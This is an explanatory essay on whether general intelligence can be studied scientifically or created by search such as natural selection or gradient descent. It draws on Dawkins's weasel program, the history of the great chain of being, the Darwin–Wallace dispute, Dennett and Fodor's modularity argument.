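# Whether general intelligence can be studied empirically or created by search

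## What the two questions ask, and how they connect

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including tasks new to the learner. Humans have more of it than any other animal, and since the 1950s researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build machines that have it too. Arguments about that effort depend on two questions. The first is whether science can observe, measure and explain general intelligence, as it does with heat or digestion. The second is whether a search could produce a generally intelligent system, even if nobody running the search knew how such a system works. A search is any procedure that tries candidates, scores them and uses the scores to choose what to try next.

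The two questions can have different answers, though people who doubt that general intelligence can be studied empirically often doubt that search can create it, and vice versa. They usually think the mind is too complex, or too unlike the rest of nature, for either. Even within empirical study, observing, measuring and explaining are separate achievements. Instrument makers were building thermometers some two centuries before physicists could explain what heat is.

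### Four sceptical claims

Scepticism about general intelligence comes in at least four versions. People often run them together, though they need quite different evidence.

The boldest claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible in principle. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the thesis of their earlier book, that AGI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems and no model we can generate captures the behaviour of such systems. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023) identifies a further premise in that book, that engineers could reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain in software. The argument needs this premise to get from "we cannot model it" to "we cannot make it". Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have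 shown at most a practical impossibility with current mathematics, since they never rule out kinds of model that nobody has invented yet. For the question about search, the premise about emulation looks like the weak point, because natural selection produced brains without modelling anything.

A more modest claim is that the task is intractable, meaning solvable in principle but needing time that grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* offers a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. A reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), objects that the same proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, which machines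 have done well for years. The reply argues that this problem arises because the proof does not precisely define "human-like" and ignores inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others.

People who say general intelligence can't be measured are more often objecting to its definitions than making a claim about nature. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful definition of AGI must include a way to assess progress, and they find that popular definitions fail this requirement. OpenAI, for instance, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so a tester would have to check them against a list of tasks that never stops growing. Goldfeder and colleagues instead recommend measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

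The same paper defends the remaining claim, that general intelligence is not one thing. On this view, humans are specialists in what mattered to their survival, and feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human chess player ever, plays far worse than a program that is not especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of those, and that real brains handle a tiny fraction of the possible problems. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) starts from a similar premise but concludes that if human intelligence is mostly a stock of brittle, domain-specific expertise, then an "archipelago" of specialised modules would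 also deserve to be called general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use the term differently, to describe correlations between abilities, which they summarise in a statistic called the g factor, and not simply how many abilities someone has.

Some of these claims are incompatible. Anyone who calls the problem intractable accepts that a solution exists. A search could produce a collection of separate experts as well as a single faculty, so the claim that intelligence is "not one thing" is a bigger worry for people trying to measure it than for those trying to build it. Both groups would have difficulty if intelligence couldn't be measured, because a search also depends on scores.

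### Building without understanding

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the question about knowledge doesn't have to come first, because people can make a thing without a theory of it. They do so in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing that superhuman AI would be catastrophic. Their example is fire, which humans made long before they understood the chemistry of combustion. They suggest treating "intelligence" as a label for an observed phenomenon that nobody yet understands well. The phenomenon's existence seems hard to deny, since by their count humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none.

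AI engineering already works largely this way. In another part of the supplement, *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the training code, which is ordinary readable software, from the mass of numbers it produces, which is the AI itself. Engineers know a good deal about the code and very little about how the numbers work.

The fire example shows that a theory is not always necessary, but it does not show that trial and error would be enough to create intelligence, which may be much harder to stumble on than fire. Another important difference is that whoever first struck a fire could see and feel that it had worked, while success in creating intelligence may be harder to recognize.

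### Search, natural selection and gradient descent

In *Re: Genius dogs*, a post to an internet mailing list, Damien Sullivan (1997) briefly described search: do a bunch of things, "see what happens; pick the thing that worked best; repeat." Every such procedure needs a way to propose candidates and a way to tell which worked best. Computer scientists call the scoring rule a fitness function, a term borrowed from biology.

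Natural selection is the spread, without foresight, of heritable variants that leave more offspring. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Where all three hold, the population changes. Suppose some finches have longer beaks, raise more chicks because of them, and pass the beaks on to those chicks. Long beaks then become common, though no finch or breeder aimed for them. Inheritance matters as much as selection, because if chicks had beaks of random length, each generation would lose what the previous one had gained.

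Gradient descent is the search that engineers use to train neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Engineers define a loss, a single figure for how wrong the network's outputs are on some batch of examples. Calculus then gives, for every parameter at once, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss (the full list of these slopes is the gradient). The computer moves all the parameters a small step that way, takes a new batch, and repeats:

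new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient of the loss)

A loss is a fitness function with the sign flipped, as Arthur notes, so evolution and gradient descent have the same basic structure. They differ in how they produce the next candidate. Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, most are neutral or harmful, and the good ones are identified only through the births and deaths of whole organisms. Gradient descent computes an improvement before making it, and it works on a single network without a population.

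Natural selection and gradient descent differ greatly in how much information they can absorb. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that selection on human ancestors could fix only a handful of bits per generation, all of which had to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes that then had to grow a brain. Gradient descent recalculates billions or trillions of parameters with every batch. But they add that natural selection can change how an organism gets built, while gradient descent only fills in numbers within a design that engineers have already fixed.

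The contrast between blind and computed steps is less sharp than it looks, though. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a simple kind of artificial evolution that adds a small random number to every parameter of a network and compares the loss before and after. It keeps the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows. They proved that as the mutations become very small, this procedure becomes gradient descent plus random noise, and that averaging over many runs cancels the noise. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) goes further and argues that evolution is usually associated with gradient-free methods only because of how computer scientists happened to program it, since R. A. Fisher had already described natural selection as a kind of ascent in his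 theorem of 1930. However, Whitelam and colleagues' proof concerns the direction in which a network drifts, and it does not show that the two methods need the same amount of computation.

It also takes the loss as given, and the two processes do differ here. *The selfish machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the difference between blind and guided selection as the most important disanalogy between biological evolution and the evolution of AI, and uses domestication to explain it. Dog breeding selects by a criterion, as gradient descent does, whereas in the wild nobody chooses and whatever reproduces more becomes more common.

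### Dawkins's phrase

The standard illustration of what selection adds to chance comes from Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The task is to produce a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, by random typing. The line has 28 characters and the keyboard has 27 keys (the capital letters and a space), so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰. A computer guessing ten million strings a second would need around 4 × 10²⁵ years on average, nearly three quadrillion times the age of the universe.

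Dawkins then changed the procedure. The new program starts from a random string, copies it many times with occasional errors, and uses the copy that matches the target in the most places as the parent of the next generation. In three runs, it reached the phrase after 43, 64 and 41 generations.

Dawkins did not publish all the settings, but Elsberry, in *The "Weasel" Saga*, wrote a version with 250 copies per generation and a 1 in 27 chance of redrawing each character at random. In the run that Elsberry prints, the best string had 10 characters right after 10 generations and 20 right after 18. Progress then slowed, with the best string staying at 25 for seven generations, and the run finished in generation 41. It produced 10,250 strings in all, compared with about 10⁴⁰ possible strings.

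The gain comes from selection, not from the copying itself. By Elsberry's formula, a copy of a string with 27 correct characters loses almost one of them on average, because an error can spoil any of the 27 but can improve only the one that is still wrong. But more than a third of the copies keep all 27, so among 250 there are many that are no worse than the parent, and about one generation in eight contains a copy that gets the last character right too. The program keeps the best copy and discards the rest. If the error rate is set to 100 per cent, the copies inherit nothing and the program goes back to blind guessing.

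Arthur gives the mathematics for a simpler variant that works like a combination lock, in which the wheels that show the right letter stay put and the rest spin again. With an alphabet of b characters and a phrase of length L, blind guessing takes b^L tries on average. This cumulative search takes bL − (L − 1) tries, even if the letters must be found strictly in order. With 27 characters, each extra letter in the phrase multiplies the tries for blind guessing by 27 but adds only 26 to the cumulative search. Adding more searchers barely helps blind guessing. With a 26-letter alphabet, a billion searchers making a billion guesses each could expect to find a phrase of about 12 letters.

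Dawkins acknowledged in the book that the toy program leaves out a great deal. It compares every string with a distant target that the programmer typed in beforehand, so the programmer can never learn anything new from this kind of search. Evolution has no target and favours only what survives and reproduces now.

Dawkins's example also rewards every correct letter, whatever the other letters are, and lets strings of gibberish survive along the way, whereas organisms have to be viable at every step. Arthur compares this with the puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time using only real words: HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL will do it, but for other pairs of words the path may be very long or may not exist. The lock formula assumes that there is a path. Dawkins's example therefore rebuts the argument that anything so improbable could never arise by random variation, but it leaves open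 whether a series of small, rewarded steps leads to general intelligence.

### Where the score comes from

The score was trivial for the phrase, but it is the main difficulty for intelligence, and it connects the question about search to the question about measurement.

On 6 October, in *Re: Genius dogs*, the thread in which Sullivan was writing, the philosopher Nicholas Bostrom (1997) had put forward a hypothesis about a person of normal intelligence who knows the basics of programming and has an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms. He suggested that less than a week of teaching would enable this person to program the computer to achieve superintelligence. Given the hardware, a sufficiently simple learning rule or simulated evolution might be enough. Sullivan replied that the method was already known: try things and keep the best.

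The next day Bostrom pointed out that the search still needed a fitness function, code that decides whether a given candidate is intelligent. With one, the search is easy on such a machine, and even trying every possibility would work in principle. Inspecting the candidates by hand would take too long, so the programmer has to write this code, but it is unclear how to formalise intelligence. An existing IQ test will not work. Bostrom's example was Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles. A search scored on them would find a network that answered those particular puzzles in some ad hoc way and could do nothing else.

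The person with the computer could therefore manage without a theory of intelligence, as the fire example suggests, but would still need a test to detect it. That test would have to do more than sort people, since a search will also select systems that pass without being intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith make a similar complaint about the benchmarks developers use for current AI, arguing that leaked test material, faulty questions and strategic optimisation have compromised prominent ones. The need for a reliable test makes it awkward to hold both that general intelligence is unmeasurable and that engineers could select for it directly.

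Natural selection produced intelligence without understanding it or testing for it, and supporters of the evolutionary argument for AI build on this fact. But because reproduction was the only criterion, intelligence spread only in lineages where it helped its owners leave descendants. Selection keeps complicated traits only while they are useful, which is why, in Arthur's example, fish that move into caves lose their sight.

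An engineer can do the same by scoring something other than intelligence, in a setting where intelligence is the best way to get a high score. On 10 October, Bostrom suggested that a strategic game with many players who could build things would be a better place to evolve intelligence than a realistic model of the early Earth. Developers score today's language models largely on how well they predict human text, and *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* describes this as a problem that requires some form of intelligence.

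Even so, someone has to recognize when the search has succeeded. Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, imagined running Tierra, a program by the ecologist Thomas Ray in which small pieces of code compete and reproduce, on an immensely fast computer until the average organism had grown large. Finney expected a huge tangle that would take years to study. It might contain human-level intelligences talking to one another in fragments of code, but the experimenter couldn't tell where one ended and the next began.

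## The great chain of being in claims about mind and machines

Long before computers, people believed that mind was too unlike the rest of nature for anyone to explain or build it. From the Middle Ages to the late eighteenth century, most educated Europeans placed everything that exists on a single scale, the great chain of being, which ran from matter through plants, animals and humans to angels and God. If modern doubts about general intelligence are left over from that belief, they may deserve less weight than they usually get. To judge whether they are, we need to know what people inferred from the chain and which of those inferences depended on it.

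### Three principles

In *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), Arthur Lovejoy broke the idea down into three principles. The first, plenitude, holds that every kind of thing that could exist does exist. Lovejoy traces it to Plato's *Timaeus*, a dialogue about the origin of the universe. Plato's creator is perfectly good and so cannot begrudge existence to anything. After making the immortal beings, he has mortal ones made too, because the world would be incomplete without them.

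Continuity is the idea that there are no gaps between neighbouring kinds. It came from Aristotle, who observed that nature passes so gradually from lifeless things to animals that nobody can say where the boundary lies. Some sea creatures grow attached to rocks and could be either plants or animals. Seals belong to both land and water, and apes share features with both humans and four-footed beasts.

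Gradation is the idea that every kind of thing has a place in a single ranking from lowest to highest. Aristotle also supplied material for this by sorting living things according to their powers of soul, where "soul" means whatever makes a body alive. Plants can only feed and grow, animals can also perceive, and humans can do all of this and reason.

Neither Plato nor Aristotle believed in the whole chain. Aristotle rejected plenitude, writing that a thing can be possible without ever existing. He also saw that one animal may be superior to another in one respect and inferior in another, and he did not try to rank all organisms in a single sequence. Lovejoy finds the three principles fully combined only in the Neoplatonists, above all Plotinus in the third century. Continuity now seemed to follow from plenitude, because if a kind halfway between two others was possible, it had to exist.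 The chain therefore had an immense or even infinite number of links, each differing from the next by the smallest possible amount.

### Reason between animals and angels

Humans were the "middle link", the point where creatures that merely sense meet creatures that think. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that angels grasp a truth all at once, whereas humans reach it by reasoning, which means moving step by step from one thing to another. He thought that other animals could not reach this kind of truth at all, and that human knowledge was of the same kind as angelic knowledge but imperfect.

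Many eighteenth-century writers found the chain of being humbling. John Locke thought there were far more species above us than below us. Lord Bolingbroke, who scoffed at theologians' claims to know God's plans, replaced the angels with the inhabitants of other planets. The young Immanuel Kant proposed a law that these inhabitants have quicker minds the farther their planet is from the Sun, because planets that receive less heat must have living bodies made of lighter and finer matter. He thought the inhabitants of Jupiter and Saturn would see Isaac Newton as we see an ape.

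Lovejoy calls this speculation "wild but pleasing", but it shows that people who believed in the chain could easily imagine minds far better than ours, and that at least one of them thought the quality of a mind depends on what its body is made of. The doubts about making or studying minds required premises beyond belief in the chain.

### Why the lower could not produce the higher

The claim that matter or a blind process cannot make a mind requires both a ranking of beings and the assumption that a cause must be at least as perfect as its effect. The ranking alone does not explain how anything on it came to exist. Plotinus held that each level of being generates something lower than itself. *The Great Chain of Being*, a set of teaching notes hosted by Earlham College, reconstructs the reasoning that later philosophers used. They argued that dependence is an imperfection and that an effect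 depends on its cause, so the effect is less perfect than the cause. On this view, a mind could create matter, but not the reverse.

In *The True Intellectual System of the Universe* (1678), the Cambridge philosopher Ralph Cudworth argued against atheists who thought that life and mind had arisen from senseless atoms. He claimed that the universe contains a ladder of perfections, and that nothing lower on it can produce anything higher. This argument did not require a sharp line between minds and everything else. Strok (2022) points out in *La jerarquía de seres, de cuerpos y almas* that Cudworth's hierarchy included different degrees of consciousness.

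Locke gave a more careful version in Book IV, chapter x of the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), as part of a proof that God exists. He argued that something must have existed forever, since nothing comes from nothing, and that this eternal thing either thinks or does not. If it is unthinking matter, then however finely we divide it and whatever shape we give it, its particles will only knock, push and resist one another, as large lumps do. Locke found it as hard to conceive of such matter producing a thinking being as of nothing producing matter. He concluded that the first being must think and already have every perfection that appears later.

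The weak step is from particles to what they compose. The wheels in Blaise Pascal's calculating machine of the 1640s also only pushed one another, yet the machine added. Locke could have replied that the machine did not know it was adding, and that "thinking" in this proof includes awareness. This reply is fair, but it limits what the argument can show about the capacity to learn and solve problems.

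Locke had conceded in chapter iii of the same book that we may never know whether any purely material being thinks, because God could have given some suitably arranged systems of matter the power to do so. Locke found this no harder to understand than God's attaching a separate thinking substance to a body. The concession outraged some churchmen. It means that a thinking material thing involves no contradiction, and Locke's remaining objection is that matter left to itself would never come to think. Natural selection would later be an answer to that objection.

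### Descartes's two tests

In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes gave a more testable reason to doubt that machines could think. He claimed that we could not tell a machine built like a monkey from a real monkey, but that we would always have two ways to tell a machine built like a human from a real person.

Descartes's first test is language. A machine might ask what a person wanted when touched in one place and cry out when touched in another, but it could never arrange words to answer the meaning of whatever was said to it, as even the dullest people can. The second test is versatility. A machine might do some things better than we do, as a clock keeps time better, but it would fail at others. Descartes wrote that reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He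 thought no machine could in practice have enough separate arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life. He concluded that the rational soul cannot come from matter and that God must create it specially.

Neither test relies on the chain. Descartes broke it at the point that mattered most by holding that animals have no reason at all, rather than less than humans. The tests also make predictions, which is a great advantage over Locke's argument. The prediction about language has failed, since language models now give sensible answers to almost anything a person types. The argument about versatility assumes that every kind of action needs its own mechanism. Alan Turing undermined that assumption in 1936 by describing a single machine that, given the right instructions, can carry out any computation that any machine of its type can. It is still reasonable to ask whether a machine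 can be as versatile as a person, but we can't find out by counting its mechanisms.

### Putting mind and life beyond science

The other sceptical conclusion was that natural science cannot study the intellect because the intellect stands above nature. Aristotle came close to saying this in *Parts of Animals*, where he asked whether the student of nature should deal with all of the soul or only some of it. He argued for leaving out the intellect, because a natural science that covered it would also have to cover everything the intellect can think about, and no other branch of philosophy would remain. Christian writers also set the human mind apart from animal nature because they believed it shared in divine reason.

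In the nineteenth century, vitalists still made similar claims about life itself, holding that living things have some power that ordinary matter lacks. Lord Kelvin, one of the founders of thermodynamics, wrote in an essay collected in 1894 that the influence of life on matter is "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". His examples were free will and the growth of generations of plants from a single seed. He went on to call these powers infinitely different from anything that chance collisions of atoms could produce, although the word "hitherto" seems to leave room for future science.

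*Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, quotes this passage as a warning to people who doubt that machines could be intelligent. Kelvin had never seen an image of DNA or the sliding fibres that contract a muscle, and he mistook his own ignorance for a fact about bodies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to not knowing how a flipped and covered coin has landed, which doesn't make the coin itself mysterious. On this view, we are ignorant about intelligence in the same way, and we have reason to expect that it is made of ordinary parts because many earlier mysteries turned out to be.

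In the same passage, Kelvin correctly says that the animal body probably does not work as a heat engine. Muscles turn chemical energy into movement without first turning it into heat. His error was to go from "no known mechanism does this" to "no mechanism of that sort could". Textbooks oversimplify the defeat of vitalism. They often present Friedrich Wöhler's 1828 laboratory synthesis of urea, a component of urine, as the turning point, but *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts* acknowledges in a note that some historians give it only a small role.

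The record of solved mysteries is good evidence against the view that whatever seems mysterious must lie outside nature. It is weaker evidence about when anyone will solve a particular mystery. Biologists took roughly another sixty years to find the structure of DNA and the sliding fibres in muscle. The record also doesn't show that a search could produce intelligence before anyone understood it, which is where Darwin's theory mattered most.

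### Wallace against Darwin

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection, published in 1859, described how higher beings, those with more elaborate abilities, could descend from lower ones without any mind in charge. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, used the theory in 1864 to explain the development of the human mind. But in 1869, in a review of Charles Lyell's books on geology, he wrote that selection could not have produced the human intellect. He set out the argument at length in the 1870 essay *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*.

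Wallace began from a rule that Darwin also accepted, that selection favours what is useful to its owner now. Selection can therefore make a creature only slightly better than its competitors, and it cannot prepare an organ for future use. On a scale where apes' brain size was 10, Wallace put the people whom Victorians called savages at 26 and Europeans at 32. He had lived for years among people in the Amazon and the Malay Archipelago, and he rated their mental capacities as almost good enough for philosophy, but he thought their way of life required little more intelligence than an ape's. He also could not see what use the capacity for abstract mathematics would have been to early humans.

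Because the brain seemed to have evolved before it was needed, Wallace concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution, much as breeders had guided that of the dairy cow and the dray horse. In the same essay he argued, much as Locke had, that if one material element is unconscious, and a thousand of them combined are also unconscious, adding more should not produce consciousness.

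Before the review appeared, Darwin wrote to Wallace, "I hope you have not murdered too completely your own and my child". After reading it, he was dismayed and wrote that he differed "grievously" and saw no need for an additional cause to explain humans. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he publicly disputed Wallace's account of how hunter-gatherers live. He pointed out that they make weapons, tools, traps and canoes, use fire, and have language. All of this takes intelligence and helps them survive, so natural selection could have acted on it. Darwin suggested that language in particular would have driven the brain's development further once people began to use it.

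Darwin also argued that the gap in mental power between a lamprey and an ape is much wider than the gap between an ape and a human, yet countless intermediate animals fill the wider gap. He concluded that the human mind differs from the minds of the higher animals in degree and not in kind.

The American philosopher Chauncey Wright had already pointed to another gap in Wallace's case in 1870. Abilities that go beyond what people need might come along with abilities they do need. Someone whose ancestors needed to talk, plan and track animals might also be able to learn algebra, although no ancestor benefited from algebra. That is roughly what one would expect if selection had favoured a general capacity to learn, and it seems the best reply to Wallace. It leaves open the difficult question of why selection favoured such a capacity over a collection of narrow skills.

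Darwin and Wallace had little fossil evidence. Skulls found since then have filled in much of the gap in brain size between apes and humans, which supports Darwin's view that the change was gradual but does not by itself show what caused it.

Wallace's argument about surplus ability doesn't depend on the chain or a spirit world, although he had been attending séances since 1865 and his change of mind can look like a relapse into religion. He applied the theory's own standard of usefulness and reported an apparent exception, which other people could then check. Only his argument about consciousness rests on the old premise that the lower cannot produce the higher.

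Wallace denied only that unguided selection could make a human mind. Engineers who train an AI system guide selection by choosing how to score it, so his objection doesn't straightforwardly apply to them. However, Wallace assumed that the guide had to be more intelligent than the humans it produced.

### Absolute ignorance

Another of Darwin's critics, Robert Mackenzie Beverley, directly attacked the idea of making without understanding. In *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* (1867), he complained that Darwin had replaced absolute wisdom with "Absolute Ignorance" as the maker of living things. He said the whole theory came down to the claim that "it is not requisite to know how to make" a perfect and beautiful machine in order to make one, and he called this a "strange inversion of reasoning". The book originally identified its author only as a graduate of the University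 of Cambridge, and later writers often call him MacKenzie and date the remark to 1868.

In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) thinks that Beverley described Darwin's theory perfectly and was wrong only to find it absurd. Before Darwin, people accepted what Dennett calls a trickle-down theory of creation, in which each thing comes from something more exalted. Darwin replaced it with a bubble-up theory, in which simple things that copy themselves give rise to everything else.

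Dennett argues that Turing made the same reversal for thought. In Turing's day a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and many had degrees in mathematics. Turing realised that they didn't need to know what arithmetic was, because what a human computer does at each moment depends only on the symbols in view and a current "state of mind". A machine can do arithmetic perfectly, without understanding any of it, by following a table that lists what to write and which state to enter next for every combination of symbol and state.

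Dennett argues that competence comes before comprehension. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest so that it gets all the food, but it has no idea why it pushes them out. The larva of the caddis fly builds a food sieve with many of the design features of a lobster trap. There are good reasons for those features, but neither the larva nor natural selection ever thought of them. In Dennett's view, comprehension develops from such abilities in stages, and a full mind never suddenly appears. Cells consist of proteins that understand nothing, and Dennett asks why comprehension should be the one ability of living things that can't be built from uncomprehending parts.

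Dennett's later paper *Comment on Schliesser* (2018) calls Darwin's and Turing's ideas "sibling species" of the same inversion. Darwin showed that the maker of a skilled thing need not understand it, and Turing showed that the thing itself need not understand what it is doing. Turing's machine still needs a table of instructions from somewhere, and Turing himself understood arithmetic very well. Creating AI by search without a theory of intelligence needs both ideas, since the table must also come from a process that doesn't understand it. Turing suggested something of this kind in 1950, with a "child machine" that an experimenter would vary and select much as evolution does.

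Dennett says that there is a path from absolute ignorance to artificial intelligence, "a long series of lifting steps". Darwin's and Turing's ideas remove a general reason for thinking that there can't be one, but they don't show how long it is. Similarly, Dennett's question about comprehension is a good reason to expect no exception, but someone with specific evidence of one can still answer it.

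### What the chain's history can show

Ragan (2009), in *Trees and networks before and after Darwin*, finds that naturalists had largely abandoned the chain by about 1780, long before Darwin. The voyages of discovery brought back a huge number of new species, but these did not fill the gaps between the known ones. Nobody could find a sensible place in the chain for coral polyps. Carl Linnaeus pointed out that plants and animals resemble each other most in their simplest forms, so the highest plants do not lead on to the lowest animals, and the arrangement looks more like a V than a line. In 1721 Richard Bradley had tried to rank creatures by their body parts, and admitted that on this basis humans belonged in the middle of the chapter, among the beasts.

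*The platypus in Edinburgh* (Jenkins, 2016) describes the great chain of being as a commonplace of natural history into the early nineteenth century. In 1802 the anatomist Everard Home still used it to make sense of the platypus and its relative the echidna, which he regarded as a link between mammals, birds and amphibians. Biologists today recognise no single ranking of living things, so arguments that depend on one fail. This includes arguments friendly to AI, such as those based on the idea that progress is a climb past the mouse and the chimpanzee to the human.

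Dismissing scepticism about AI because of its origins would be a mistake, since a belief can have a bad origin and still be true. Many modern sceptics don't use the chain at all. In his Chinese Room argument, John Searle imagines answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* explains that Searle was attacking the idea that success in conversation is enough to show understanding. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* describes how John Lucas and Roger Penrose used Kurt Gödel's theorem about unprovable truths in arithmetic to argue that human mathematicians can see truths that a given formal system cannot prove. These arguments may be wrong, but they don't depend on a ladder of perfection. Dennett calls Searle and Penrose "mind creationists", which makes their position sound more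 like Beverley's than it is. The label better fits another of his examples, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who accepts natural selection wholeheartedly but thinks that it could not have produced human minds without God's help, a position close to Wallace's.

The secular objection closest to the old causal premise is probably that a machine can do only what its makers know how to tell it to do. Ada Lovelace made this point in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* quotes a later version from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1887 that every reasoning machine is "destitute of all originality, of all initiative". Turing replied that we can program a computer to produce answers we cannot predict. Unpredictability is weak evidence of originality, since dice are unpredictable too. But the objection assumes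 that someone wrote the machine's abilities into it, which isn't true of abilities found by search.

The chain also encouraged the opposite of scepticism. If neighbouring kinds differ by the least possible amount, then humans can be only slightly more rational than the next animal down. Bolingbroke drew this conclusion, and Locke wrote that some animals seem to have as much reason as some people. Darwin's claim that minds differ in degree owes more to the chain's principle of continuity than to Descartes, who denied that animals have any reason. So even if the chain shaped modern opinion, we can't tell from that alone whether it made people more or less sceptical.

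Historians also question the method behind such stories. Lovejoy treated the chain as a bundle of "unit-ideas" that keep their identity as they pass from one thinker to another. In *Lovejoy's the Great Chain of Being after Fifty Years*, Wilson (1987) separates criticisms of Lovejoy's readings of particular thinkers from criticisms of his method, especially the notion of a unit-idea. Wilson finds the readings reasonable within Lovejoy's framework and considers the method still useful in a modified form. *Lovejoy's Readings of Bruno* (2010) is harsher, arguing that Lovejoy's statements about method were mainly meant to make the history of ideas an independent subject and don't describe how he actually worked.

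Lovejoy warned that people in different periods can reach the same conclusion for entirely different reasons. A modern engineer who says that machines will never really think may sound like Cudworth without having inherited anything from him. To show influence, one would need evidence of how the engineer reasons, not just a similar conclusion.

Some writers on religion and AI now use the chain openly. They suggest that comparing ourselves with machines could do for us what comparison with angels did for Aquinas, and that a modernised chain should include AI alongside animals, humans and angels. They think AI already exceeds us in smartness, the ability to solve problems, but has none of the understanding and feeling that we share with animals. Their evidence includes chatbot blunders from around 2020, such as advising someone who had lost control of their fingers to look for them on a hand.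 Newer systems rarely make such mistakes, so the argument now depends mostly on the claim that a system which works by statistical relations between words cannot understand them. The proposal also treats smartness and understanding as independent scales, so a being can be above us on one and below us on the other. Aristotle declined to rank animals in a single line for the same reason.

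## Arguments that general intelligence is beyond scientific understanding

Aristotle left the intellect out of natural science because it can think about everything, so a science of it would have to cover everything too. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Fodor did not think that minds were outside nature, and as Steven Pinker points out in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), he did more than anyone to defend the theory that thinking is a form of computation. But he expected the theory to work only for the specialised parts of the mind.

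### Fodor's First Law

Fodor divided the mind into modules, such as the systems for seeing and for parsing speech, and central systems, which decide what to believe and what to do. Modules are fast, automatic and, most importantly, "encapsulated", meaning that they use only their input and their own store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you measure them, because the visual system can't use what you have learned.

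Central systems differ in two ways. They are isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows could be relevant to anything else. Someone who finds the front door open might think of burglars, last night's wind, or a sister who has a key, and nobody could list all the relevant facts in advance. Central systems are also "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because the support for a belief depends on the whole set of beliefs around it. Whether a hypothesis is simple, for example, depends on what else the person already accepts. Fodor took both properties from science, where "our botany constrains our astronomy" if anyone can find the connection, and assumed that everyday thinking works the same way.

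The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Central systems settle what a person believes.
2. Any belief may bear on any other, and the support for each depends on all of them.
3. An encapsulated system could not do this, so central systems are not modules.
4. Science succeeds where it can isolate simple parts that behave alone much as they do in place.
5. Central systems have no such parts, so science will not explain them.

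Fodor proposed a "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", that the more global a mental process is, "the less anybody understands it". He was also pessimistic about studying the brain. If every process can use all the information, there is no reason to expect particular brain areas to do particular jobs, and neuroscientists would be unable to match areas to jobs.

The first three steps are fairly secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009) considers objections to them and finds the most promising one in the work of Peter Carruthers. He allows a module to draw on some outside information, as long as it can't draw on all of it. But that only shows that central systems might be modules in a looser sense than Fodor's.

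The fourth step is much weaker. Even the systems that Fodor thought science could understand aren't clearly separated in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that an area once thought to respond only to faces also responds to cars and birds, and that Broca's area, long associated with producing speech, helps people recognise actions. Neuroscientists have still learned a great deal about vision and language, so progress can't require neatly separable parts.

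Murphy (2019), in *On Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science*, reviewed what psychologists had learned about central processes since Fodor's book and concluded that big advances on decision making and analogy had falsified Fodor's prediction. Murphy accepts that central processes may be messier than modules but finds no clear argument in Fodor that this prevents us from understanding them. These advances refute the claim that central processes can't be studied empirically at all. But the First Law is only a comparison, so psychologists could make progress on both modules and central processes and still understand central processes less well.

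Part of Fodor's worry was whether any computer could think globally. *Yes, it does*, a critique of Fodor's later book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, separates two problems. One is that a thought can have properties, such as simplicity, that depend on the plan or theory it belongs to. The other is how a system can find the relevant facts without checking all of them.

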